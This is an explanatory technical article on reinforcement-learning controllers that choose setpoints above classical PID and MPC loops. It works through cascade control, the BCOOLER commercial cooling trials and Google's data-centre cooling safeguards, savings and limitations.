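# Learned Controllers That Adjust Setpoints Above Classical Control Loops

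## What is a setpoint, and what does a learned controller do with it?

A setpoint is the target value that a control loop tries to hold, such as 7 °C for the chilled water that cools an office building. Factories and large buildings contain many such loops. In each one, a simple controller adjusts an actuator, such as a valve, pump, fan or heater, until a measured value matches the setpoint. Traditionally, a human operator, a written rule or an optimisation program has chosen the setpoints. Over the past decade or so, engineers have begun to try learned controllers, which choose setpoints using a model, usually one trained by reinforcement learning. The existing loops still control the actuators.

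Engineers call the layer that chooses setpoints the supervisory layer, and the fast loops below it the regulatory loops.

### One tank, one loop

An electric heater warms water flowing through a tank, and the process downstream needs that water at 60 °C. The thermometer reading is the measurement, 60 °C is the setpoint, and the difference between them is the error, which is 3 °C when the thermometer reads 57 °C. The controller uses the error to set the heater power, the water warms, and the thermometer gives a new reading. This repeating cycle is called feedback control because the result of each adjustment comes back as the next measurement. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as the active use of a plant's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay near their setpoints. In the tank, colder inflow is a disturbance.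 Without disturbances, an operator could set the heater power once, and no controller would be needed.

Most industrial loops use the PID law, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$u(t) = u_0 + K_p\left[\,e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right]$$

Here $u$ is the heater power, $e$ is the setpoint minus the measurement, and $u_0$ is the power at rest. Engineers tune the other three numbers for each loop.

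The proportional term responds to the present error. With $K_p$ at 10 percentage points of power per degree, an error of 3 °C adds 30 points. If the inflow turns colder, the tank needs extra power permanently, but this term supplies extra power only while an error remains, so on its own it never quite brings the tank back to the target. If a disturbance would shift the uncontrolled tank by $\Delta$ degrees, the leftover error is $\Delta/(1+KK_p)$, where $K$ is the number of degrees the tank eventually warms per point of power. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) systems, includes a simulation of a heated room with $KK_p = 8$. A 3 °C fall in outdoor temperature left the room 0.33 °C off target.

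The integral term removes that remainder by adding up the error over time. With $T_i$ at ten minutes, a steady error of 3 °C adds another 30 points of power every ten minutes, and the sum stops growing only when the error reaches zero. The derivative term responds to how fast the temperature is changing and slows that change. With $T_d$ at one minute, it reduces power by 5 points when the water is warming by half a degree a minute. Engineers seldom use it in chemical plants or buildings, so most "PID" controllers there are really PI controllers.

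Integral action has a defect called windup, which matters when choosing setpoints. If the heater is already at full power and the water is still too cold, the sum of past errors keeps growing, and the water must later overshoot the setpoint to bring that sum back down. In another simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, a room controller stayed active for eight hours while the heating plant was off, and the room overshot by more than 6 °C after the restart. Standard countermeasures kept the overshoot below half a degree. A setpoint that the plant cannot reach would also cause windup in a loop without such countermeasures.

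### Loops above loops

A controller's output can also be the setpoint of another controller. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) gives the standard example, a chemical reactor inside a jacket of heating or cooling fluid. The outer loop compares the reactor's temperature with its setpoint and outputs a setpoint for the jacket's temperature. The inner loop then brings the jacket to that temperature. Engineers call this cascade control, and according to Skogestad it came into wide use in the 1930s, along with PID. The inner loop corrects disturbances in the jacket before they affect the reactor much, and the outer loop doesn't have to handle the valve's quirks.

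Cascade control depends on the inner loop being clearly faster. Call the two loops' time constants $\tau_1$ (outer) and $\tau_2$ (inner), a time constant being the time a loop needs to cover about 63% of a change. For a simple pair of loops the combined behaviour follows from the roots of

$$\tau_1\tau_2 s^2 + \tau_1 s + 1 = 0,$$

and these are real, meaning the pair does not oscillate, only if $\tau_1/\tau_2 \ge 4$. Skogestad recommends a ratio between 4 and 10. The separation costs time. In a stack of four loops, each ten times slower than the one below, a bottom loop that responds in 10 seconds implies a top loop that responds in 2.7 hours. The rule applies to neighbouring layers of any kind, so a learned controller should also let the loops settle before it changes their setpoints again.

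Above the PID loops many refineries and petrochemical plants run model predictive control (MPC), typically on a scale of minutes. An MPC controller holds a mathematical model of the plant. At each interval it reads the plant's current condition, predicts $N$ steps ahead, and searches for the sequence of moves that minimises a cost such as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\lVert x_k - x_s\rVert_Q^2 + \lVert u_{k-1}-u_s\rVert_S^2\right),$$

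where $x_k$ is the predicted condition of the plant, $u_{k-1}$ the move that leads to it, $x_s$ and $u_s$ the targets for both, and $Q$ and $S$ the weights on missing them. It applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. The search can also include operating constraints, which are bounds on measured plant variables such as a maximum reactor temperature. A plain PID loop has no place for such a bound; engineers can only tune it so that violations are unlikely. In the usual arrangement, as Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, describe it, the moves that MPC computes are themselves setpoints for PID loops.

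Economic optimisation is the top layer of the control hierarchy. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) gives its timescale as hours or a few days, compared with seconds for the regulatory loops. The optimisation uses a steady-state model to find the operating point with the lowest cost, where cost is roughly the price of raw material and energy minus the value of the product. The cheapest point often lies at an operating constraint. Because every plant fluctuates, the setpoint has to keep a margin from the constraint, and that margin costs money for as long as the plant runs.

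Few real plants have every layer. Skogestad notes that industry usually has no automatic optimisation layer, and the lecture slides *Supervisory control* describe manual control as still common. Supervision also does not require MPC. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) uses the example of a cattle barn with one fan, which normally runs at 50%. Three simple controllers respond to too much carbon dioxide, too much heat and too much cold, and selectors (elements that pass on the largest or smallest of several signals) determine which controller's output reaches the fan. Carbon dioxide has priority, so the barn's temperature may fall below its 5 °C minimum on a very cold day. Logic of this kind in the lower layers sometimes overrides the value that a supervisor requests before it reaches the equipment.

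Protection layers stand apart from this hierarchy. They are independent safeguards, such as trip systems and relief valves, that act when control has failed.

Computers were choosing setpoints long before machine learning was used in industrial plants. In *Control and the Digital Computer*, Bennett (2002) reports that two Shell engineers proposed using digital computers for supervisory control of chemical processes in 1951. The first industrial computer control system went on line in March 1959 at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. It took in 103 measurements and had 14 outputs, of which five drove the reactor feed valves directly and nine adjusted the setpoints of conventional analogue controllers. According to the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas*, the system raised operating efficiency and lowered catalyst costs. Computers did not take full control of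 a plant's valves until 1962.

### Reinforcement learning, with the loops inside the environment

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning decisions by trial and error. The learning program, called the agent, deals with an environment in steps. At each step it receives a description of the current situation, the state, and outputs an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward, that scores the result. The agent's rule for turning states into actions is its policy, which in current work is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards,

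$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Because trial and error on a working plant is expensive and possibly dangerous, most of the training takes place in simulators.

For the chilled water in the office building, the state might contain room temperatures, the weather forecast, the time of day and the electricity price. The action is the water's setpoint. A typical reward, in the form that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give, is

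$$r = -\left(w_E \times \text{energy cost} + w_C \times \text{degrees outside the comfort band}\right).$$

The designer picks the weights $w_E$ and $w_C$. Under this reward, an overheated room incurs a penalty that a large enough energy saving will outweigh. Brandner and Lucia observe that reinforcement learning mostly handles hard limits through penalties of this kind, which discourage violations without ruling them out.

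*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a plant settles much faster than prices change, each choice of setpoint is a separate optimisation problem, and simpler methods than reinforcement learning will do. When the plant and prices change at similar speeds, the sequence of setpoints matters. For example, cooling a building before the afternoon price peak costs money now and saves it later, so only a method that looks ahead will choose to do it.

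An agent that writes setpoints acts on the plant only through its control loops. If the agent issues a setpoint every ten minutes to a PID loop that takes a reading every second, the loop computes 600 actuator moves before the agent's next decision. The next state reflects all of those moves, plus any disturbances in between. The "environment" of the textbook definition is therefore the plant together with its loops, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues draw it that way in their diagram of the building case.

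A tight inner loop mostly makes learning easier, because it responds to a new setpoint in nearly the same way whatever the valve's peculiarities. But retuning the loop changes the agent's environment, even if the physical equipment stays the same, and a policy trained on the old behaviour may no longer fit. The agent is also bound by the loop's physical limits. If the tank heater is already at full power, raising the setpoint from 60 to 65 °C adds no heat. The loop's response also depends on its accumulated integral, which a temperature reading does not reveal. Sensors give only a partial picture of a building in any case, so designers usually add past readings and forecasts to the state.

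### Four places where learning can attach

Choosing setpoints is one of several jobs a learned controller can do. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues classify designs by what the learned controller outputs, regardless of the algorithm used to train it. Their categories come from building control but also apply to other plants.

| Role of the learned controller | What it writes | What it needs from the plant |
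|---|---|---|
| Tunes the loop | The PID gains | Write access to the gains of an existing controller |
| Replaces the loop | Actuator commands | Full authority over the actuators, usually with a layer underneath that enforces limits |
| Works with MPC | A reference trajectory, computed jointly with the optimiser | A calibrated model, forecasts and price signals |
| Chooses setpoints | Setpoints and schedules | A setpoint that software can write |

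In one example of the last role in their review, an agent chose the target supply-water temperature for an office heating system, and the existing loops tracked it. In a reactor study that illustrates gain tuning, the agent adjusted the PID settings as the catalyst aged and never issued an actuator command.

The categories in the table overlap. The MPC row is the least precise because it covers both a policy that learns from an optimiser's past solutions and one trained through a model of the plant. A learned controller that gives economic targets to an MPC layer, which then enforces the constraints, fits that row and the setpoint row equally well. Brandner and Lucia train an agent that outputs both the recipe for a chemical batch, including its setpoints, and the gains of the loops that track it. Comparing the setpoint role with direct control of the actuators requires evidence that the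 table does not provide.

A setpoint is a single number that passes from one program to another, so engineers can put safeguards between the two. A range limit sets the lowest and highest setpoints the loop will accept, which may be constant or vary with conditions. A rate limit caps how far the setpoint may move per step or per minute. A model check predicts the effect of a proposed setpoint, then accepts, changes or rejects it. Reversion automatically returns control to the incumbent controller, meaning the rules, operators' settings or optimiser that previously chose the setpoints. An operator veto lets a person refuse a setpoint or switch the learned controller off.

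## How does a working installation turn sensor readings into setpoints?

BCOOLER was a learned controller that chose setpoints for the cooling plants of two commercial sites. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. DeepMind and Google built BCOOLER and tested it with Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe it in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) in enough detail to follow a single decision from start to finish, and they openly discuss what went wrong.

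Both plants produced chilled water. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that removes heat from the water returning from the building and passes it to a second circuit, the condenser water, which carries it to cooling towers outside. Running the towers harder uses more electricity, but it makes the condenser water colder, so the chillers need less. The best balance depends on the weather, the load and the number of machines running. On cold days some plants can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, which engineers call free cooling.

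The existing controller was a rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations, which turned machines on and off and gave each one its setpoints. BCOOLER wrote its commands to the same control points. Under either controller, the closed loops in the equipment tracked the setpoints.

### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes BCOOLER received a new set of readings. The plant offered 176 measurements, and the team selected 50 that mattered, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. If a sensor had dropped out briefly, the software filled the gap with a recent value. BCOOLER then had about a minute to produce 12 numbers. For one of the sites, Luo and colleagues list these ranges:

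| What BCOOLER set | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water temperature, separately for each of three chillers | 40–52 °F (4.4–11.1 °C) |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42–52 °F (5.6–11.1 °C) |
| Cooling-tower temperature | 40–100 °F (4.4–37.8 °C) |
| Condenser-water flow | 700–5,400 gallons per minute |
| Pressure difference across the chilled-water circuit | 12.5–20 psi |
| Chillers running with compressors | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
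| Chillers running in free cooling | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Condenser-water pumps running | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1, 2 or 3 |

Seven of BCOOLER's 12 output values were setpoints in the ordinary sense. The other five specified how many machines should run, so BCOOLER controlled slightly more than setpoints, though the building's own control system still carried out every command. BCOOLER always produced all 12 values, and the plant used only those that applied to its current mode.

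BCOOLER's policy generated a long list of possible actions and scored each one. The team did not use a neural network to turn readings directly into an action, partly because they saw no easy way to build one whose outputs would satisfy every constraint.

The full list of combinations would have been too long. Even with only four values for each of the seven continuous settings, including every possible count of machines gives $4^7 \times 432$ combinations, or about 7 million. BCOOLER instead built the list one setting at a time, discarding values that broke a constraint before moving on to the next setting. This left around 100,000 candidates. When more remained, BCOOLER randomly removed some to bring the list back to about that size. Each setpoint could change only in whole steps and only up to a maximum distance from its previous value, which effectively limited its rate of change. Most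 candidates were close to the current settings, but a few were farther away so that BCOOLER could make a large correction when needed.

Ten neural networks then scored the candidates. They had the same structure but started training from different random weights and received the data in different orders. Each network took the 50 readings and the 12 proposed values and returned 25 predictions. One was the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were for operating constraints, which Luo and colleagues call observation constraints, and each predicted the highest value (or the lowest, for a lower bound) that the measurement would reach in that time.

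For every prediction BCOOLER calculated the mean $\mu$ of the ten networks and their standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small when they agree. It kept a candidate $a$ in the current state $s$ only if, for every operating constraint $c$ with upper bound $u_c$,

$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u_c .$$

The team set $\alpha$ to 1, so the controller adds one standard deviation to the networks' average prediction. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F and the networks' predictions for its peak average 44.6 °F. If the standard deviation is 0.3 °F, the total is 44.9 °F and the controller keeps the candidate. With the same average but a standard deviation of 0.6 °F, the total is 45.2 °F, so the controller rejects it.

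Among the survivors, BCOOLER usually took the candidate with the lowest value of

$$\mu_E(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(s,a),$$

where $E$ stands for the predicted energy use. Here too, disagreement among the networks counted against a candidate. But a controller that only ever picks what it already knows well never finds out about anything else, so in 5% of cycles BCOOLER reversed the sign of the second term and drew a candidate at random, with probability

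$$P(a) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,[-\mu_E(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(s,a)]\big),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Take one candidate that the networks put at 400 kW with a standard deviation of 5, and another at 395 kW with a standard deviation of 20. In an ordinary cycle the first wins, by 405 to 415. In an exploring cycle the second is the more likely draw, because its power use might turn out to be as low as 375. At 288 cycles a day, 5% is about 14 experiments a day on a working plant. Each of them had passed the same constraint filter as every other candidate.

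The chosen action then went to the building management system, the software that runs the plant's equipment. That system made its own safety checks and could alter the action before passing it on. Several times during the trials, engineers changed the program that turned BCOOLER's outputs into equipment commands. Each change altered the environment that the networks had learned, as retuning a PID loop would.

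BCOOLER's fifteen-minute horizon covered only three cycles, so it could not plan to cool a building in the morning to save power in the afternoon. In effect, it looked for the most efficient way to meet the present load.

### Why 59 constraints were certain and 24 were not

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the facility managers to write down 59 constraints on BCOOLER's actions and 24 operating constraints.

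An action constraint limits a value that the controller itself writes, such as a rule that a certain chiller's setpoint must not exceed 42 °F. Checking that rule only requires comparing two known numbers. BCOOLER ran these checks before it sent out any setpoints, and it kept any candidate that broke one of the 59 action constraints off its list. Some limits depended on values the facility manager had chosen, and several constraints could interact, but checking them required no forecasts.

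An operating constraint limits a number that the plant produces later. For example, the readings of a certain temperature sensor must not exceed 45 °F over the coming period. Those readings depend on the setpoint, but also on the weather, the people in the building and the condition of the machines. BCOOLER could only predict them, and Luo and colleagues claim only that BCOOLER satisfies these constraints if its prediction model is correct. Some limits were also complicated, such as a temperature limit defined by a nested formula of six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the facility manager.

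The usual alternative to the filter is to penalize violations in the reward. The team tried this but gave up on finding suitable penalties, because small violations were tolerable but nobody could say how much energy one was worth. The filter doesn't require that figure. Its margin of one standard deviation helps where the ten networks' predictions differ, but all ten were trained on data from the same sensors, so if a sensor is wrong, their predictions will agree and still be wrong.

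In the trials, the 45 °F limit applied to a sensor in the main supply pipe, while each chiller used its own sensor to hold its setpoint. At one point a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the main one, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F. BCOOLER detected the discrepancy from the data and set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as an efficiency that the rules had missed, which is correct if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. But the two readings alone can't show which sensor was wrong. If the main sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the same adjustment would have sent out water at 47 °F with every constraint apparently satisfied.

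### Teaching the networks that setpoints matter

The team had no accurate simulator of either plant. It had less than a year of records from the Sequence of Operations, a set of fixed rules written by experts. The rules worked, but they repeated the same actions, so many settings hardly ever changed in the records. As a result, the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load without using the setpoints. Their prediction error was low by the standard measure, but they were useless for control because they gave nearly the same score to every candidate. Their predictions also did not distinguish candidates that would break an operating constraint from those that would not.

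Luo and colleagues found this out by testing how the predictions responded to changes. They took a recorded moment, altered one setting, and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), two chillers use more power than one, while at 800 tons they use less. A network that predicted no difference failed the test. The team tested a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score, which became the main criterion for putting a new model into service.

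Two changes helped. Engineers split the networks into sections and gave each section only the inputs relevant to its predictions. They also stopped training on the incumbent's records, which were about ten times as large as BCOOLER's own, because the incumbent's rules did not vary the settings as BCOOLER's experiments did. This made learning slow, since a plant that reports every five minutes yields around 300 examples a day. The facility managers expected BCOOLER to match the incumbent within a few weeks. The networks were retrained daily on everything collected so far.

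### The decision left to a rule

In BCOOLER, a rule first set the number of chillers to run, and the search then picked the remaining settings. The team wrote the rule using engineering knowledge and past data. Choosing the number of chillers required looking further ahead because, to protect the machines, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, a controller would need to know whether the remaining chillers could cope for the next two hours. The other settings required looking only 5 to 15 minutes ahead. The trial did not include the order in which the chillers took turns, since operators could change it only every few weeks.

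The rule was new in BCOOLER, and the number of chillers strongly affects energy use, so some of the savings may have come from a better hand-written rule rather than from learning. The size of each contribution is unknown because Luo and colleagues did not test the system with individual parts removed. Conditions changed too much, and the trials were too short, to compare versions.

### Who was in control

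The Sequence of Operations ran both plants by default. When BCOOLER was ready, it began sending recommendations, but they took effect only after a building management system operator flipped a switch.

Control returned to the incumbent automatically if a constraint was violated by more than a tolerated amount, or if BCOOLER failed to produce any action, whether because of a software bug or because the constraints conflicted. Either the BCOOLER team or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off by hand if its recommendations made them uneasy, and it could not resume until Trane switched it back on.

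The violation trigger works on measurements, so it responds to a breach only after it happens. It can shorten the breach, but the filter was meant to prevent it. Reversions also helped the engineers, who sometimes discovered a data fault only because control had reverted from BCOOLER. The data faults they found included stuck sensors, physically impossible readings, and measurements in different units from their limits. Luo and colleagues do not say how often control reverted.

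### The trials

Each site ran a three-month trial in the season between warm and cool weather. BCOOLER and the Sequence of Operations alternated daily, and because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week over the course of the trial. The analysts excluded the first two hours after every handover so that the state in which one controller left the plant would not affect the other's results. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers only within matching groups, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

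BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, but only because Luo and colleagues introduce the sites in that order. BCOOLER met the operating constraints most of the time, about as often as the existing controller.

Daily alternation is a good design for a working building because it removes much of the doubt about weather and occupancy. Most claims about energy savings rest on a comparison with the previous year, when both may have been different. The baseline was also fairly strong, because engineers had tuned the Sequence of Operations while preparing the sites. Luo and colleagues expect larger savings over an average, untuned plant.

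However, the savings were smaller when the weather was hot and the load was high, although BCOOLER still beat the incumbent controller in those conditions. Luo and colleagues suggest that when every chiller and tower is running near full capacity, a program has little choice in how to divide the work. A plant in a hot climate might well save less than the headline figures, and it would save least in the hours when it used the most power.

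BCOOLER's savings grew over the course of a trial. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons, whose effects they could not separate: more training data, software fixes along the way, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Because engineers kept repairing the controller, the 9% and 13% averages can't show how a single unchanged version would perform for a year without maintenance.

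At least some of the savings came from colder condenser water. The Sequence of Operations kept the condenser-water setpoint fixed, while BCOOLER often lowered it. This increased the towers' power use but reduced the chillers' power use by more.

### Constraints that were wrong

Facility managers can readily say whether a particular situation is acceptable, but they had never had to write down in advance, as inequalities, everything that would be unacceptable. Many of the difficulties in the trials came from the constraint lists, which were the managers' best attempt at this.

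In some cycles, the constraints removed every candidate action, and control went back to the Sequence of Operations. Engineers traced the problem to contradictory constraints and worked with Trane to fix them.

The team compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the incumbent controller, the Sequence of Operations. Several times the Sequence of Operations had taken an action that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited and that BCOOLER would otherwise have taken too. The plant had already been running outside these written limits, so the team relaxed them with Trane's agreement. Some other operating constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them.

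These errors all made constraints too strict, but that may be because such errors are easier to notice, not because they are more common. An overly strict constraint can leave the controller with no candidate actions, or prevent it from achieving a saving that the existing controller achieves. A missing constraint goes unnoticed until the controller does something that nobody thought to forbid. BCOOLER was certain to satisfy its 59 action constraints, but these covered only what people had remembered to write down.

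### Google's data centres in 2018

BCOOLER was developed from an earlier system that cooled Google's own data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a learned controller was now operating the cooling directly. A 2016 system had only made recommendations for staff to carry out.

An earlier program for cooling data centres ran in the cloud and took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect future energy use and temperature, and the program selected the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checked those actions before carrying them out. Luo and colleagues describe this problem as easier than controlling cooling in a commercial building, for two reasons. Cooling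 demand in a data centre was fairly steady, while in a commercial building it changes with the number of people inside. The earlier program also did not have to coordinate several chillers, so it had fewer possible actions and constraints.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Most of them have a counterpart in BCOOLER:

| Google's safeguard, 2018 | Counterpart in BCOOLER |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints | Monitoring, with a tolerated amount of violation |
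| Automatic switch to a neutral state after a violation | Automatic return to the Sequence of Operations |
| Smooth transfer during the switch, to avoid sudden changes | None described |
| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and again on site | Action constraints in BCOOLER, then checks by the building management system |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | None described |
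| Uncertainty estimates, to discard low-confidence actions | Margin of one standard deviation across ten networks |
| On-site rules and heuristics as a backup | The Sequence of Operations |
| Human override at any time | Manual switch-off by the BCOOLER team or Trane |

The cloud program checked each action against constraints that the data-centre operators had defined, and the local system checked it again against its own list. An unsafe action caused by a software fault or a corrupted message in the cloud would therefore still have to pass the local check. The second check offers less protection against a mistake in the operators' understanding of the plant, because the same mistake could easily appear in both lists. Gamble and Gao describe eight safeguards but publish no thresholds for them and no count of how often each one acted, so their account does not show how much each one contributed.

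Google also kept the controller within a narrower operating range than the plant could have used. Gamble and Gao say that this gave up some energy savings in return for safety and reliability, and that Google meant to widen the range as the technology matured. They do not say how large the lost savings were.

Gamble and Gao report that the plant used 12% less electricity per unit of cooling when autonomous control started than it had before AI control, and around 30% less nine months later. They attribute the larger savings to the growth in training data, from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same period. The program also learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which surprised the operators and reduced the energy needed for cooling.

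The 30% figure is hard to compare with BCOOLER's 9% and 13% because it is measured against past performance, without alternating days or a matched incumbent. Anything else that changed at the data centres over those months could have contributed. The published graph also shows a trailing twelve-month average, whose early points may include months from before autonomous control began. If so, part of the rise from 12% came from those months dropping out of the average. The controller very probably saved energy, but it is harder to say how much of the 30% it caused, and the rise is weak evidence about how fast it learned.

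### Was Google's system reinforcement learning?

Rawat counts BCOOLER as the field evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling but does not count Google's data centres. Rawat wants a public first-hand source establishing that Google's controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control. Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning". They describe neural networks that make predictions and a program that picks the best predicted action, which would fit either method. Google also had a separate model predictive controller, which Lazic and colleagues described in 2018. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits that controller with a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres.

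However, Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER's core reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, citing Gamble and Gao. Many of them worked at DeepMind or Google, so they were in a position to know. Jim Gao, who led DeepMind's energy work, also calls the Google system reinforcement learning in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, though he now runs a company that sells such systems as reinforcement learning.

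Reinforcement learning and model predictive control (MPC) overlap. BCOOLER predicts the results of many candidate actions over 15 minutes and picks the best, much as MPC does. It differs from MPC in two ways. Its networks learn the total outcome of an action directly from experience, without a model that simulates the plant step by step. It also improves by acting, recording the result and retraining every day, which Luo and colleagues describe as a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. If the data-centre controller did the same, it can equally be called reinforcement learning. The statement by Luo and colleagues makes that likely, but it relies on the word "similar" in a paper about a different system, and Google has not published the data-centre controller's algorithm in comparable detail.

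### What became of the work

Both systems are now historical examples. In February 2020, Google still partly credited its AI cooling system for the efficiency of its data centres (SiliconANGLE, 2020). According to Bloomberg's *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls* (2022), DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting the cooling there in July 2022, and Google had begun offering a similar service to its cloud customers. Rawat describes BCOOLER as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

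Luo and colleagues named the lack of a simulator as one of their main handicaps and thought wide use would depend on far less engineering for each new building. Google (2024) later released a building simulator for training reinforcement learning agents, together with six years of sensor data from three of its own buildings. These help researchers who have no plant to experiment on, but they do less to reduce the work of writing and correcting 83 constraints with a facility manager.

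Gao and Vedavyas Panneershelvam, an engineer and former DeepMind colleague, founded Phaidra in 2019 with Katie Hoffman, who had worked in the industrial equipment business. Gao told Sequoia Capital that they left because a technology has to become a product before it has much effect, and that customers' data was much worse than Google's. Some customers stored sensor readings for no more than 90 days. Phaidra kept the same basic arrangement, with a cloud program on top of the plant's existing controls. By 2026 it had raised $120 million and employed roughly 90 people, according to GeekWire. It was also working with Nvidia and two data-centre companies on a program that monitors the computers' power draw and starts extra cooling before the temperature rises.

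Independent evidence has grown more slowly than the business. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns data-centre operators that the double-digit savings in published reports are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what they could achieve at their own sites.

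## Why not let the learned controller drive the valves and motors itself?

A neural network that can output a water temperature can just as easily output a heater power, and reinforcement learning doesn't require a PID loop in between. Many designers keep the loop anyway, partly for ordinary control engineering reasons and partly because of how much an agent would have to learn to control the equipment directly. Even in research on the regulatory loops themselves, many approaches add learning to a PID controller instead of replacing it, according to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. Most studies that compare the two arrangements use simulated plants or robots.

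### What the loops do between decisions

Suppose an agent controls the heated tank and chooses an action every ten minutes. The inflow then turns colder, which would eventually cool the uncontrolled tank by 9 °C, with a time constant of 20 minutes. If the agent sets the heater power directly, the power stays fixed until the next decision, and by then the water may have cooled by $9(1-e^{-10/20}) \approx 3.5$ °C. If the agent sets the temperature setpoint instead, the PID loop starts adding power at its next reading, a second later. With $KK_p = 8$, the proportional term alone limits the temperature drop to 1 °C, and the integral term removes the rest.

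A direct agent that decides every second has far more to learn, because it makes 86,400 decisions a day, compared with 144 for an agent that decides every ten minutes. The discount factor makes this worse. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Those 100 steps last nearly 17 hours for the ten-minute agent, long enough to prepare for an afternoon price peak, but only 1 minute 40 seconds for the one-second agent. The designer can move $\gamma$ closer to 1, but then each decision's effect on the total reward is harder to pick out.

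A loop also makes an untrained policy less harmful. Choosing random setpoints within a sensible range keeps a tank under control, though at odd temperatures, whereas choosing random heater powers gives no control at all. Bloor and colleagues tested something close to this on a simulated chemical reactor. Their network outputs PID gains, and a PID layer uses the gains and the current error to set a coolant temperature and an inlet flow. The agent tunes loops instead of choosing setpoints, but the experiment does compare a network with a loop beneath it to one without.

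The network with the PID layer began training at a higher reward than the direct network and improved faster. It had 16 neurons per layer, while the direct network needed 128 to reach comparable training performance. On a test schedule partly outside the training range, the PID version scored −1.33 (closer to zero is better), an ordinary PID controller with fixed gains scored −1.77, and the direct network scored −2.08. In a test with an unmeasured jump in feed concentration, the PID version scored −1.38 and the direct network scored −1.76. Bloor and colleagues do not mention giving the direct network a running sum of past errors. Some of the gap may come from the lack of this integral term, which a designer could add as an input.

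The arrangement also helps if the agent's program crashes, because the loop keeps holding the last setpoint. That setpoint may become wasteful as conditions change, but the plant stays regulated. If the agent controlled the heater directly, a crash would leave the power fixed at a level suited only to the conditions at that moment. BCOOLER's designers went further by handing control back to the incumbent.

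### What a supervisor cannot repair

An agent that only chooses setpoints cannot retune the loops below it. If a loop oscillates because its gains are too high, it will oscillate around whatever setpoint the agent chooses.

A controller tuned well at one operating point can also fail at another. The reactor in Bloor and colleagues' study turns substance A into the product B, and then B into the by-product C. Heating raises the yield of B until the coolant reaches about 390 K. Above that temperature, the second reaction consumes B so quickly that more heat lowers the yield. The PID controller needs a much smaller gain there, possibly one of the opposite sign. When the setpoint for B was close to its maximum concentration, the fixed PID controller became unstable, and so did the learned tuner, which had never trained in that region. A setpoint agent above either one could only have avoided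 the region, although a plant that sells B would earn most there. Further training that included the region taught the tuner to lower the gain, and its score improved from −4.04 to −2.07.

That result suggests letting an agent tune the loops as well. *Learning to Tune a Class of Controllers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a trial in the ore-grinding (comminution) circuit of a South African platinum concentrator. The agent trained entirely in simulation, on thousands of randomly varied processes. At the plant, it used the past hour of data from two water-flow loops to choose new gains for their PI controllers.

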